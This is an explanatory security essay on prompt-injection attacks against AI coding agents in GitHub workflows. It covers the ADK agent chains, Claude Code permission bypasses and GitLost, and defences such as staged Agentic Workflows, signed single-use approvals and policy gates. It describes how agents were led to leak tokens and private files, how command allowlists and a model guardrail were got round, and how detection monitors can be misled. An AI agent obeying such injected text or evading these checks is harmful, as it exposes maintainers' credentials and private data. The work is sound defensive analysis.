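The script contained one restriction, a check on each command before the agent ran it. The check rejected commands containing the special characters a shell uses to combine commands, then required the first word to be either git, which tracks versions of code, or gh, GitHub's command-line tool. Engineers usually prefer this kind of allowlist, which refuses everything not listed, to a list of what is forbidden.

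The check on the first word failed because a program's name is a poor guide to what the program can do. Git can start other programs, so approving git also approved anything it could be made to run. Developers use this feature every day, for example to run tests automatically before they record a change, and a setting specifies where git finds the scripts.

The agent could also write files, and that tool had no check. The Hacker News traced this to a default in the script that enabled every tool the Antigravity software offers. An attacker could have the agent write a program to disk and then have git run it. Both steps were permitted because the command check did not cover the contents of files. To be effective, the restriction had to cover every tool that could change what a later command would do, not just the tool that ran commands.

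A third problem would have remained even with a perfect command filter. Both permitted programs ran with the bot's token, which made them confused deputies. The agent could post comments or push code as adk-bot using only commands the allowlist was meant to allow.

RyotaK found a similar weakness in the GitHub workflow for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A permitted command for viewing an issue also accepted web addresses, so the model could leak a secret by placing it in an address that the attacker controlled. Anthropic replaced the command with a wrapper that accepts only an issue number. The wrapper is much closer to the fixed table of requests in OpenSSH's monitor, but it gives up some of the flexibility that makes shell access useful to an agent. By June 2026 RyotaK had reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, which suggests that a filter on a general-purpose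 shell makes a poor zone boundary.

Limiting an agent to narrow tools is not enough either. The triage agent that began the first chain had only three tools, and all of them looked harmless. But posting a comment under a collaborator's name is itself a privilege in a repository where comments start privileged workflows.

### What the credentials could do

| Credential | Known powers | What remains unknown |
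|---|---|---|
| Job token in the Gemini workflows | Edit issues and comments, submit and dismiss reviews, change labels | Little, since the workflow files stated its permissions |
| adk-bot's personal access token | Comment as a collaborator, start workflows, push to the bot's copy, open pull requests | Its exact scopes, and whether it could push to the main branch |
| Google Cloud service-account key | Use Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, in a project for managing GitHub | Any further permissions |
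| Google API key | Run the Antigravity agent | Its limits |

The fix workflow's file declared permission to write to the repository's code, but this applied only to the job token. The agent used the bot's personal access token instead, so a reviewer could not tell from the declared permissions what the agent's token allowed.

Lisichkin thinks the personal access token was probably one of GitHub's older "classic" tokens, whose scope might have been limited to public repositories. Even that scope includes writing code to public repositories, and adk-python is public. Whether the token could change the main branch would also depend on the account's role and the branch's protection rules. Lisichkin says in his timeline that the token "remained broadly scoped" on 2 July, but in his main text he says its scopes cannot be confirmed from public data.

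A stolen copy of adk-bot's token could also have worked for months after the job ended, whereas a stolen job token works for at most six hours when the job runs on machines that GitHub provides.

Lisichkin's video shows the second chain from the injected issue to the bot's token arriving at a server he controlled. The Hacker News describes Pillar's demonstrations as researcher-controlled. It asked Pillar about the test environment and the credentials used, but had received no answer by publication. It identified no attacks by others and no compromised ADK release. The problem was not in the library that developers download.

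Pillar calls the case the first practical exploitation of one agent by another in a production environment. The vulnerable configuration was in production, but the evidence of exploitation comes from Lisichkin's own tests. RyotaK had also published an attack chain from a public triage agent to a privileged one on 1 June, the day before Lisichkin first wrote to Google.

### Google's reply

Google accepted the first report within a day, but its reward panel later decided not to pay. The panel reasoned that an attacker could use the stolen token to tamper with a pull request, but that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious change. Google does not reward reports that depend on deceiving someone in this way. Google gave Lisichkin an honourable mention and said it had hardened the repository, but did not describe how.

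The panel was right that the first chain ended at a human decision. GitHub marks edited comments, so an attentive maintainer might have noticed the forgery, and the maintainer could always read the code. Lisichkin credits Google's review requirements with preventing a compromise. But his scenario weakens that protection because it falsifies the record a busy maintainer uses to decide how closely to review the code. By comparison, Anthropic paid RyotaK $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus for flaws that could let an attacker gain write access to a repository's code without fooling anyone.

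Google said its staff also import and review code internally before it reaches the codebase, which lowers the chance that a malicious change would have reached ADK's users. This argument covers less of the second chain than of the first, because an attacker could have used stolen credentials immediately to act as adk-bot or run AI models in Google's cloud project. When Pillar published on 3 August, Lisichkin was still waiting for the panel's verdict on the report on this chain.

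Google acted quickly on the second chain, deleting the analysis and fix workflows and a similar one that analysed pull requests in a change dated 9 June, four days after the report. According to The Hacker News, Google explained in the accompanying message that the workflows processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. None of the three files was in the repository on 4 August.

### A signal that untrusted text cannot produce

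DevVaibhav07 proposed adding the maintainer check to the triage workflows. This would have kept outsiders from starting those workflows directly, but it would also have stopped the triage agents from answering newcomers as they arrived, which was much of the agents' purpose. A project that wants public triage has to assume that strangers can influence what the triage agent does, and then check which of the agent's possible actions another workflow would accept as permission.

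Several plausible signals fail this test. A comment from a collaborator fails, as the ADK case shows, and so does a label, because the triage agent had a tool for adding labels. Checking that the account belongs to a person also fails. Anthropic adopted such a check after RyotaK found that its Claude Code workflow let in every GitHub App, whatever the App's permissions. Anyone can create an App and use it to open an issue in a public repository. The check uses the account type GitHub reports, which must be "User", and adk-bot would have passed because it was a user account.

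A maintainer check can fail even when a maintainer wrote the original command. In RyotaK's chain, an attacker could use a token stolen from the triage workflow to edit an issue after a trusted user posted it and before the privileged agent read it. The agent would then attribute the attacker's words to the trusted user. Anthropic's workflow now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow was triggered.

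An agent that read strangers' text, or anyone using a credential from the machine where it ran, could produce each of these signals. An authorisation signal must therefore require something that no such agent or machine holds, such as a maintainer's own login confirmed with a second factor. Replacing the comment with an approval button would not be enough if adk-bot's token could give the same approval through GitHub's API. Lisichkin likewise asks for a control that a prompt injection cannot forge.

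Much of the repair to the ADK triage agent was easy. A job token with permission to write to issues and pull requests can post comments and add labels, so the agent could have done this work without a collaborator's account. One agent's comment could then no longer have started another agent, and a maintainer would have had to approve each hand-off.

Such an approval determines only who may start the privileged agent. It can be tied to a particular task and version of the text, as signed approvals are, so that it doesn't cover later edits like those RyotaK described. But even with a maintainer's genuine approval, the ADK fix agent would still have read the stranger's issue with the bot's token in its environment.

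## Read-only agents and vetted writes in GitHub Agentic Workflows

Software projects had to keep strangers' material away from credentials long before they used AI agents, because testing a pull request means running its code. A test job that runs an outsider's code with access to a publishing key has the same fault as the ADK fix agent.

GitHub offers two triggers for pull requests. The ordinary one withholds secrets from changes from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository). The other, called pull_request_target, gives the workflow access to the main repository's secrets and can give it a token with write access. Maintainers use it for chores such as labelling, and it is safe as long as the workflow never runs anything from the pull request. If the workflow fetches and builds the proposed code, its author, who may be a stranger, controls a privileged job.

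InfoQ (2026) reports that an account named hackerbot-claw got its own code to run in five of the seven repositories it targeted between 21 and 28 February. They included the security scanner Trivy and awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go. The account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker may well have been a model, but the attack on awesome-go didn't depend on there being a model in the repository's workflow. The workflow used the privileged trigger and fetched the outsider's code, a flaw that a person could have exploited just as easily.

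A 1 March advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, archived by Openwall (2026), warned that the campaign was also looking for workflows that used unvalidated input in their steps. Palo Alto Networks' *The GitHub Actions Worm* explains that outsiders control fields such as the title of an issue or pull request, and that a carelessly written shell step can run part of that text as a command. The shell does this directly, without a model turning the title into commands as happened at Cline.

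These flaws also occur in large projects. According to UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took*, Novee Security scanned about 30,000 high-impact repositories and found more than 300 with dangerous workflows, some of them at Microsoft, Google and Apache. A comment or pull request from any free account could be enough to exploit these workflows.

### The artefact between two workflows

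The usual remedy is to split the work between two workflows. The first is unprivileged. It builds and tests the proposed code, then saves the results as an artefact, a bundle of files that GitHub stores for later jobs. When it finishes, GitHub starts the second workflow, which has write permission but never runs the outsider's code. The second workflow downloads the artefact and might post the test results as a comment.

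The outsider still controls the artefact, because their code ran in the job that wrote it. They can usually edit the first workflow's file too, since GitHub takes that file from the pull request. The test results may therefore be false. If the artefact also contains the number of the pull request to comment on, the outsider can change it and send the comment somewhere else. In the worst case, the second workflow unpacks the files over its own scripts and then runs the overwritten scripts, which gives the outsider's code access to the credentials.

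In the four-level model, the artefact is at level 0 and stays there when another machine downloads it, so the second workflow needs its own gate. It can unpack the files into an empty folder, accept only a number where it expects one, and compare the pull request with the commit that GitHub recorded for the first run.

GitHub has also begun to block some dangerous runs. The Hacker News describes a default refusal that applies to some pull requests from forks, which a workflow's author can override with a setting that has "unsafe" in its name. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. This hold has hampered Gheist, a campaign in which attackers use stolen tokens to plant workflows that print a repository's secrets. The security company Wiz has tracked Gheist since September, and every public run it examined was still on hold,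 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. GitHub does not hold runs in private repositories, where Wiz saw the planted workflows finish.

### Stages fixed by the compiler

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the same division to AI agents. Maintainers write a workflow as a text file, with a header of settings followed by instructions for the agent in ordinary English. A compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow, and an agent such as Claude, Codex or GitHub Copilot carries out the instructions.

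GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. The compiler therefore splits each workflow into stages and fixes which components run in each stage, their permissions, what data the stage produces, and which later stages may use that data. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the resulting jobs.

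| Job | What it may do | What it passes on | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | Check the user's role and the workflow's expiry date | Permission to continue | Activation job |
| Activation | Clean the text that started the run | Sanitised text | Agent job |
| Agent | Read the repository and propose writes | An artefact with the proposals and any code changes | Detection job, then output jobs |
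| Detection | Read the artefact | A pass or fail verdict | Output jobs |
| Output jobs | Make one kind of change each, such as adding a comment | The change itself | Conclusion job, which reports the results |

The agent can only propose a comment, by calling a tool that adds it to a queue. Nothing in the queue reaches GitHub until the agent has exited. OpenSSH's monitor, by contrast, answers each request while the unprivileged process waits. GitHub's queue lets later stages examine all the proposals together, but the agent can't see the result of one write before it plans the next.

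The compiled file sets the order of the stages by listing each job's dependencies, and GitHub starts a job only when those dependencies have finished and the job's conditions hold. An agent that has followed a stranger's instructions still can't skip the detection job, because it has no token that can write to the repository and can't start an output job early.

The compiler also rejects settings it does not recognise and fixes each third-party component to an exact version. In strict mode, it refuses to give the agent's job write permission. But an output job relies on its position in the file to run after the checks, whereas a system that enforces order with credentials would require proof that the checks took place. Anyone who can change the file can change how the stages connect, and these controls do not cover a separate workflow with its own write token.

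### Keeping credentials out of the agent's container

A queue for writes is of little use if the agent can find a token and write to GitHub directly. In April 2026, Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* described "Comment and Control", research in which text in pull requests and issues led three widely used agents to reveal credentials they could access. Filtering what an agent publishes is a weak defence because there are many ways to encode a key. The credentials therefore have to be stored where the agent can't read them.

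GitHub runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the job's machine, with a firewall that allows connections only to listed domains. Agents usually reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. In GitHub's setup, a gateway in a separate container starts those servers and holds their credentials. A proxy in another container adds the model provider's API key to each request the agent sends to the model.

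An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore use the model for the rest of the run but can't steal the key, as with the private key in OpenSSH. GitHub warns that the proxy does not authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so any program running there can use the model at the project's expense. This is ambient authority again, though it covers much less than a GitHub token does.

Coding agents are hard to isolate because they need compilers, libraries and scripts already installed on the machine. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. According to the May 2026 version of the *Security Architecture* page, however, the agent can read and write the home directory, where developers' tools often keep credentials. Whether the agent has access to secrets may therefore depend on what earlier steps in the job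 saved and which folders the setup hides.

### One comment's path through the stages

Suppose the maintainers of a small public software library have a workflow that answers comments on bug reports. Its header allows one comment and two labels per run. A stranger comments that the bug also affects version 4.2, mentions a maintainer by name and links to an outside website. In a passage that GitHub's web page doesn't display, the stranger also tells the agent to open a dozen new issues and publish any credential it finds.

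By default, only people with write access to the repository can start a run, so this one would end at pre-activation. These maintainers want to help newcomers, so they have opened the workflow to everyone. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* labels that setting high risk in public repositories.

The activation job then cleans the comment. It changes the maintainer's name to prevent a notification, and replaces the link with the word "redacted" because the domain is not on the project's list. It also converts the markers that hid the passage into ordinary parentheses. GitHub's diagram describes the output as "Safe for AI consumption", but the sanitiser removes only dangerous markup, so the hidden passage, which is plain English, reaches the model in full.

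The agent can read earlier comments through the gateway. In public repositories, the gateway by default removes anything that did not come from an owner, member or collaborator. This integrity check runs before the model reads the text, but it would hide most of what a triage agent needs, so the maintainers lower the threshold. Even at the default setting, the filter works on tool calls, so it would miss a comment that the workflow had already placed in the prompt. It also relies on the author's status, as the ADK dispatcher did, so a comment by adk-bot would have passed.

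If the model obeys the hidden passage, it searches its container for credentials and finds none. It proposes twelve issues, which are not created because the header allows only comments and labels. It also proposes a reply to the bug report. A redaction step masks the exact values of known secrets in the job's files, and the job uploads the proposals as an artefact.

In the detection job, another model reads the artefact along with the workflow's original instructions. If it finds nothing wrong, an output job checks the number of comments, removes unwanted links and posts the reply. This job's token can write to issues but can't change code. A second job adds the labels.

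The stranger has gained at most two labels and one comment whose wording they influenced. That comment could still do harm. For example, it could recommend a malicious package by name, which would leave the filter no link to remove. GitHub acknowledges this limit, saying that a compromised component still influences the artefacts it passes on. The same limit applied to an outsider's test results in the older two-workflow pattern.

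The comment appears under the identity of the token that the output job uses. This is a custom token if the maintainers have stored one under the expected name, and the ordinary job token otherwise. If the custom token belongs to a collaborator and another workflow accepts comments as commands, the project has recreated the first ADK chain, even though the queue itself is sound.

The agent job can also leave files behind. GitHub's diagram shows the job restoring a cache when it starts and saving one when it ends, before the detection job has returned a result. GitHub's later restriction on cache writes applies to this run, but not to a scheduled agent that reads the same comments overnight.

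### What fixed checks and a model's verdict can guarantee

Some of the checks between the agent and the repository are ordinary code. If the header allows three pull requests per run, the code blocks a fourth, no matter what the agent read or how persuasive it was. As with Bhattarai and Vu's checker, this holds only if the code is correct and every write goes through it.

The guarantee covers only what the code tests. The one-comment limit applies per run, so a stranger who can start fifty runs may get fifty comments. The redaction step removes known secrets only in their exact form, so an encoded copy would pass. The link filter accepts GitHub's own domains by default, so it would allow a link to a repository the attacker owns. The form check in the invoice pipeline had the same weakness.

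The detection stage tries to judge meaning, which fixed code does badly. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a model looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes, and answers yes or no for each. One yes fails the run and blocks every write. The page gives no figures for how many attacks the model catches.

The stage can't guarantee that it will catch any particular attack, because the text it judges may contain instructions meant for it. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so wording that misled the agent may also mislead the stage. It therefore falls short of Clark and Wilson's standard for a gate, and a comment that passes should keep its low integrity label.

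The setup around the model does provide a guarantee, because the detection job has no write permission and writes stay blocked if it crashes or loses its connection. An attacker who controls the job's verdict can make it pass a bad proposal, but the fixed checks still apply, as they would without the detection stage. The attacker can also make it fail every run, which stops the agent from answering. The stage adds a second model call and some false alarms, but it gives a compromised model nothing new to misuse. Maintainers can turn it off with one setting, and GitHub suggests doing so temporarily as one response to persistent false alarms.

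Maintainers can add their own scanners, but these need the same scrutiny. The April 2026 version of the *Threat Detection* page included sample code for Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe". The sample lets the proposals through if the model's reply contains the string "safe". Because "unsafe" also contains that string, this deterministic check would also let the proposals through every time Llama Guard flagged them.

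### GitLost and the permitted comment

In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows that required no unauthorised write. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It also had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

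Levi opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository, then posted the contents of both in a public comment. The published evidence comes from Noma's own test repositories, so it doesn't show that anyone lost data this way. Levi calls the attacker unauthenticated, though opening an issue requires a GitHub account, which is free.

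The write controls were unlikely to stop the leak, because the workflow was allowed to post the comment, and a README contains no key for a redactor to recognise and changes no code. Levi says that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but that after repeated attempts, adding a single word made the model reframe its answer instead of refusing. A safeguard that a change of wording can bypass relies on a model's judgment and shares its limits. The detection stage could not easily have caught the leak either, because it receives only the artefacts and can't look up whether a quoted file is private.

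The leak depended on whoever set up the workflow giving the agent a broader token than the default. A job token works only in its own repository, so an agent with no other credential could not have opened the private file. To let an agent read across the organisation, the maintainers have to create and supply another token. The agent was still "read-only" in that it couldn't change anything, but reading a private repository is itself a privilege, and the workflow had given it to an agent that was also reading an outsider's text.

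I don't think this makes the maintainers solely responsible, because GitHub's documentation gave them reason to expect protection. The February 2026 version describes a lockdown mode that switches on when a workflow in a public repository uses a custom token stored under a particular name. GitHub said this stops the token from reaching private repositories, but the mechanism it described instead limits what the agent sees to items written by people who can push code to the repository.

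That rule filters content by author, so it concerns integrity. It can keep a stranger's issue from reaching the agent, and if it blocks all text from strangers, the attack never begins. But a trusted colleague presumably wrote the README in a private repository, so the filter would let it through. If an instruction reaches the agent by another route, such as the prompt, the rule does not keep that file secret. In the May 2026 documentation, the default filter also covers public repositories without a custom token, but it still sorts content by the author's standing and whether the project has merged it.

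The check on who may start a workflow has a similar gap. In GitLost, an automation triggered the workflow by assigning the issue. If the check looks at the account behind the event, it covers the automation but not the outsider who wrote the issue text. Projects often assign new issues automatically, so an outsider may not need to wait for a person to act.

### Limiting what the agent can read

Vetting writes protects the repository from bad changes, but protecting private data also requires tracking what the agent read before it wrote. The same comment is harmless if its text came from a public file and a leak if it came from a private one, and a filter that checks only the comment can't always distinguish the two. Labels on confidential data can carry that information from the file to the comment. GitHub has announced controls that would account for whether a repository is public or private,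 the distinction needed to prevent GitLost.

Until a system tracks this, the dependable fix is a token with narrower permissions. An agent that reads strangers' issues and replies in public should be able to read only what is already public. An agent that needs private code can run separately and post its results to a private repository. Even then, the private agent should not take instructions from a public issue and pass its answers back through a shared file, because that would merge the two zones again.

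Blocking copied text would be less dependable than keeping a private file out of the agent's reach. Even a perfect filter for quotations would miss a paraphrase, or a fact about the file that the agent reveals through its choice of label. If the agent can add either, both or neither of two labels, a run can convey two bits without any comment. GitHub excludes covert channels of this kind from its threat model, and a project doesn't have to worry about them if the agent can't access the private file.

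These restrictions are a problem for projects that want to use private knowledge in public answers. A support agent without access to the private roadmap can't tell a user that a fix is planned for next month. GitHub's manual-approval setting doesn't let a person check each reply, because it pauses a workflow before it runs, when the approver can see the user's issue but not the agent's answer. GitHub also recommends that agents first propose changes in an issue or pull request for people to preview, but if an answer draws on private files, the preview has to be in a private repository too.

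## Signed approvals and policy checks that keep stages in order

The compiled file in GitHub Agentic Workflows fixes the order in which jobs run. Many business pipelines also run in a fixed order, but without a check between stages to decide whether data may continue. Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a typical example in *Weird Machine Compositors*, on a platform that connects a company's web forms, databases and mail. A public form collects a name, an email address and a question. The second stage adds details to the request, the third formats a reply, and the last sends it using the company's stored credentials.

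The form's text is untrusted when it arrives. The platform treats it as "workflow data" after the second stage and "processed data" after the third, then passes it to the mail service in a fully trusted call. Each stage gives its input the same trust as the stage's own surroundings, without any explicit decision to trust the sender. Cohen and Fogel call this trust laundering. In the four-level model, the text should stay at level 0 throughout, because enriching and formatting are ordinary processing and no gate endorses the result.

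*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls it "trust inheritance" when one component of a language-model system accepts another's output without an independent check. Schwarz tested four models in August and September 2025, using text alone and never executing their output. The tests therefore show how models interpret indirect instructions, but not how often a working pipeline would act on them.

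A fixed order doesn't protect the mail stage if that stage accepts any well-formed request. A compromised earlier stage, or anything else that can reach the mail stage, can send one. To let the mail stage refuse requests that skipped a check, each request must carry proof that the check took place.

### Checking an approval before acting on it

A gate can supply this proof with a message authentication code (MAC), a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, but without the key it is not feasible to produce the right value for a new message. An approval $A$ and its code $\tau$ might look like this:

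$$A = (t, s, h, n, e), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{MAC}_k(A)$$

Here $t$ is the task, $s$ is the scope (the permitted action and the resource it may touch), $h$ is a hash of the exact bytes that will run, $n$ is a number that the gate never reuses, and $e$ is the expiry time.

Suppose an agent has to delete forty duplicate customer records. It writes a short script, and a gate compares the script with the list of duplicates and issues an approval. Only the executor holds the database password. Before running the script, it recomputes the approval's authentication code, compares the task, scope and expiry time with the request, hashes the script to confirm that it is the approved one, and checks that the approval's number $n$ is not in the record of used numbers. If every check passes, it adds $n$ to the record and runs the script.

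A component that has read a stranger's email might try to forge an approval to delete every customer record. It can copy the approval's format, but it can't produce a valid code without the key, so the executor rejects the request. The executor also rejects a request with no approval, because it has no valid code.

Next, the component replays the genuine approval with the original script. The code is valid and the hash matches, but the executor has already recorded $n$. Deleting the same forty records twice might do no harm, but paying an invoice twice would.

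An attacker can also alter an approval or the script it covers. Changing the scope from the forty duplicates to all customers changes the message, so the code no longer matches. If the attacker swaps the script instead, the code still matches, but the new script has a different hash. The executor must hash the same copy that it runs, or someone could swap the file after the check.

This approval proves only that one gate did its work. With several gates, each can demand the previous gate's approval and include its code in its own:

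$$\tau_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_j}(j, t, s, h_j, n_j, e_j, \tau_{j-1})$$

Gate $j$ checks that its input matches what gate $j-1$ approved, and issues no approval if the earlier one is missing. A request that skips a gate therefore can't get the approval that the last stage requires. Each gate needs its own key, since gates that share a key could issue one another's approvals. A component that can check a MAC can also create one, so designers who don't want the executor to be able to create approvals use public-key signatures, which have separate keys for signing and checking.

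*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports failures in versions of a system that lacked two of these checks. An early version verified the declared intent of an action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, swapping the file after approval led to the deletion of a decoy. Once the system compared the actual bytes, none of the seven swapped files ran. A later version let agents reuse approvals and blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts. The rate rose to 100% when Jing made approvals single-use. The recorded verdicts had looked normal, and Jing found the fault only by replaying a used approval.

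### Repeated requests, side effects and changed records

A single-use approval doesn't guarantee that an action happens only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The payment succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks again. A gate that tracks only used approval numbers issues a new approval, and another $500 leaves the account, even though neither approval was used twice.

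Agents can propose a high-risk action again even when no attacker is involved. Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

The remedy is a permanent record of what the user confirmed and how many times it may happen. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record back instead of a new allowance. The team built one version that passes signed approvals around and another that keeps everything on a server. Both prevented every duplicate in the tests, so the protection comes from the record rather than the form of the approval. The receiving service must also recognise repeated requests, because a crash just after payment leaves the executor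 unable to tell whether the money went out. The system also relies on accurate descriptions of its tools. When the team mislabelled state-changing tools as read-only, 97% of the security test cases ended in unsafe execution.

Checking a command's exact bytes doesn't establish what the command will do. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code permission to run one git command that records changes to a project. The project contained a hook, a script that git runs automatically, and this hook first added every changed file to the record. In 9 of 20 runs, the record therefore included an edit that the approval gave no reason to expect, and in eight of those nine, the agent had issued the command exactly as approved.

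Wang also built an approval token that lists the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. It stopped a helper agent from reusing the main agent's approval, but it would have blocked only the one hook run in which the agent added a second command. Wang's paper is a working draft about a single product, and he planted the hook himself, so the 45% rate doesn't predict how often this happens in practice. But the mechanism is real, since Git's ability to start other programs also defeated the command allowlist in Google's ADK repository.

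The facts behind an approval can also change. A buyer might cancel the order for forty chairs after the match gate has approved the invoice. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes adding a hash of the data that the approval relied on. If that data had changed, the executor would refuse the action and the system would have to assess it again.

### A compromised validator in a four-agent pipeline

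An executor can check an approval correctly and still carry out a bad action if the component that issues approvals has failed. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in a four-agent pipeline. The Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher gathers information, the Validator decides whether to approve the action, and the Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email headers. The Researcher and the Validator both use the model Gemma 4 31B.

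The team wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition. When authorisation is on, the Executor requires a signed, single-use token for the task and checks the action against a separate policy. When it is off, the Executor needs only the Validator's approval.

In the first attack, which poisons the agents' shared memory, the team replaced the Validator with a routine that approves everything without calling the model. They measured the damage in two ways:

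$$\text{unsafe action rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe tasks executed}}{\text{all unsafe tasks}}$$

$$\text{judgment bypass rate} = \frac{\text{attacked unsafe tasks that escaped genuine review}}{\text{all attacked unsafe tasks}}$$

Authorisation cut the unsafe action rate from 100% to 0% with no loss of safe tasks. The judgment bypass rate stayed at 100% because the Validator was still compromised, but its approval alone was no longer enough to allow an action. That bypass rate is not evidence of how models behave, since the replacement routine had no way to refuse.

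Safin and colleagues then tested the token and the policy separately, against an attacker who held the signing key. The token alone gave no protection, because the attacker could sign anything. The policy alone stopped every unsafe action, just as the two had together. They write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They ran this comparison with only one seed, which gave 60 trials per condition.

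The attacker also held the key in the main experiment, so the fall from 100% to 0% is evidence for the policy but not for the token. The team states that a token resists forgery and replay when the attacker lacks the key, but did not test this. Jing's replay and file-swapping tests give the claim some support. Moving the key out of the Validator would not be enough on its own, because a compromised Validator could still request a genuine signature if the component with the key signs whatever the Validator approves.

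The first policy copied the labels the team used for scoring, so its decisions were bound to be correct, and the 0% unsafe action rate showed only that the Executor followed them. The team therefore wrote a second policy by hand, which had no access to the labels and listed the permitted actions and the resources each could touch. The rate was again 0%. But the same team had written the tasks, and the second policy matched their labels on all 60 tasks, whereas a company's policy would face requests that the people who wrote it had not thought of.

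In the second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document falsely claiming that someone had already approved the action. No unsafe action ran, even without authorisation, because the claim made the Validator more likely to block tasks. But the Validator also blocked 59.3% of safe tasks without authorisation and 49.1% with it. Authorisation can't explain the lower figure, since it can only block more tasks. Results varied so much between seeds that the 95% interval for the 49.1% figure runs from 28.1% to 70.0%. An outsider able to plant such a document could stop about half of the pipeline's useful work, but could not get an unsafe action executed.

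Adding a filter reduced the share of tasks wrongly blocked to 7.4%. The filter is an extra call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the text. Without those claims, the Validator judged more tasks on their merits, but it also approved 4.2% of the unsafe ones, up from none. The policy blocked all the unsafe tasks that the Validator approved. The filter can't approve or block tasks itself, so the policy check still applies when the filter makes a mistake.

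The planted claims were blatant, and Safin and colleagues warn that the filter may not work as well against an attacker who adapts to it. They also tested only one model and one pipeline design. The policy's protection should depend less on the model than the filter's does, because the policy never reads the retrieved document.

### Separation of duties on one machine

In accounting, separation of duties is the rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. Clark and Wilson's purchase example follows it. Jing applied the rule to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks for confirmation. An executor rechecks the approval and runs the action, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent can't modify the gate, its policy or the log.

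Jing assumed the agent itself was the attacker and wrote 313 test cases, including ordinary work, openly dangerous commands, disguised versions of forbidden commands, tampering after approval, and broken components. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could run, and the denial figures cover 54 ordinary tasks.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks denied |
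|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox limits which files a program can change, whatever command it uses. Adding one cut the success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, so a good part of the final protection came from the operating system and not from separating the roles. The gate checks the text of a command, which can refer to the same file by many different names. The sandbox acts when the program tries to change the file, so disguising the file's name in the command matters much less.

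Most of the 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The simulation had predicted none of these five, so the similar rates are less reassuring than they look. One of the five attacks deleted a file outside the permitted folder, on a different disk volume where the sandbox did not restrict deletion.

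The gate denied no ordinary tasks. All six denials came from the sandbox, which allowed work in a smaller area than the gate's policy did. The gate approved work in the temporary folder, and the sandbox then blocked it. Aligning the two would recover some of the lost work without changing any rule about dangerous actions.

Jing also tried the simpler alternative of telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times. Although Jing used the setting meant to minimise randomness, repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. The gate always gives the same answer for the same action and policy.

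The models let through between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised attacks. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone might approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. The models' figures could be much lower if an attentive person answered these requests. The two sets of tests also used different samples.

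The auditor's log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about four and a half times slower. Lost records affect more than later investigations, because an executor that has no record of a used approval could accept it again.

Agents with separate roles also need separate authority. Jing cites an industry warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. The ADK repository had this weakness, since one agent's comment could authorise another agent.

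### Where proposals with explicit zones put the model

Several recent designs draw these boundaries as named zones. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) uses four, *AEGIS Trust Boundaries* (Tannenbaum, 2026) uses five, and *AgentKernel* (2026) uses three.

| Proposal | Zones | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave Govern | Planner, context, governance, execution | Untrusted, in the planner zone |
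| AEGIS | External input, agent runtime, governance engine, tool proxy, operating system | Partially trusted, in the agent runtime |
| AgentKernel | Input world, agent core, output world | Protected, in the agent core |

Which zone the model is in matters more than the number of zones. AgentKernel puts the model and its memory in a protected core and treats everything from outside as untrusted, including the user's instructions. But the model has to read that input to do its job, and under the minimum rule, whatever it produces afterwards carries the input's low label. Its output is therefore untrusted even if outsiders can't change the core directly.

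AEGIS, a specification by Tannenbaum, comes closest to the chain of approvals described above. It forbids any direct path from the agent to the operating system. The governance engine must issue a signed grant, and the tool proxy then checks that the call matches the approved action and resource. The specification reports no tests.

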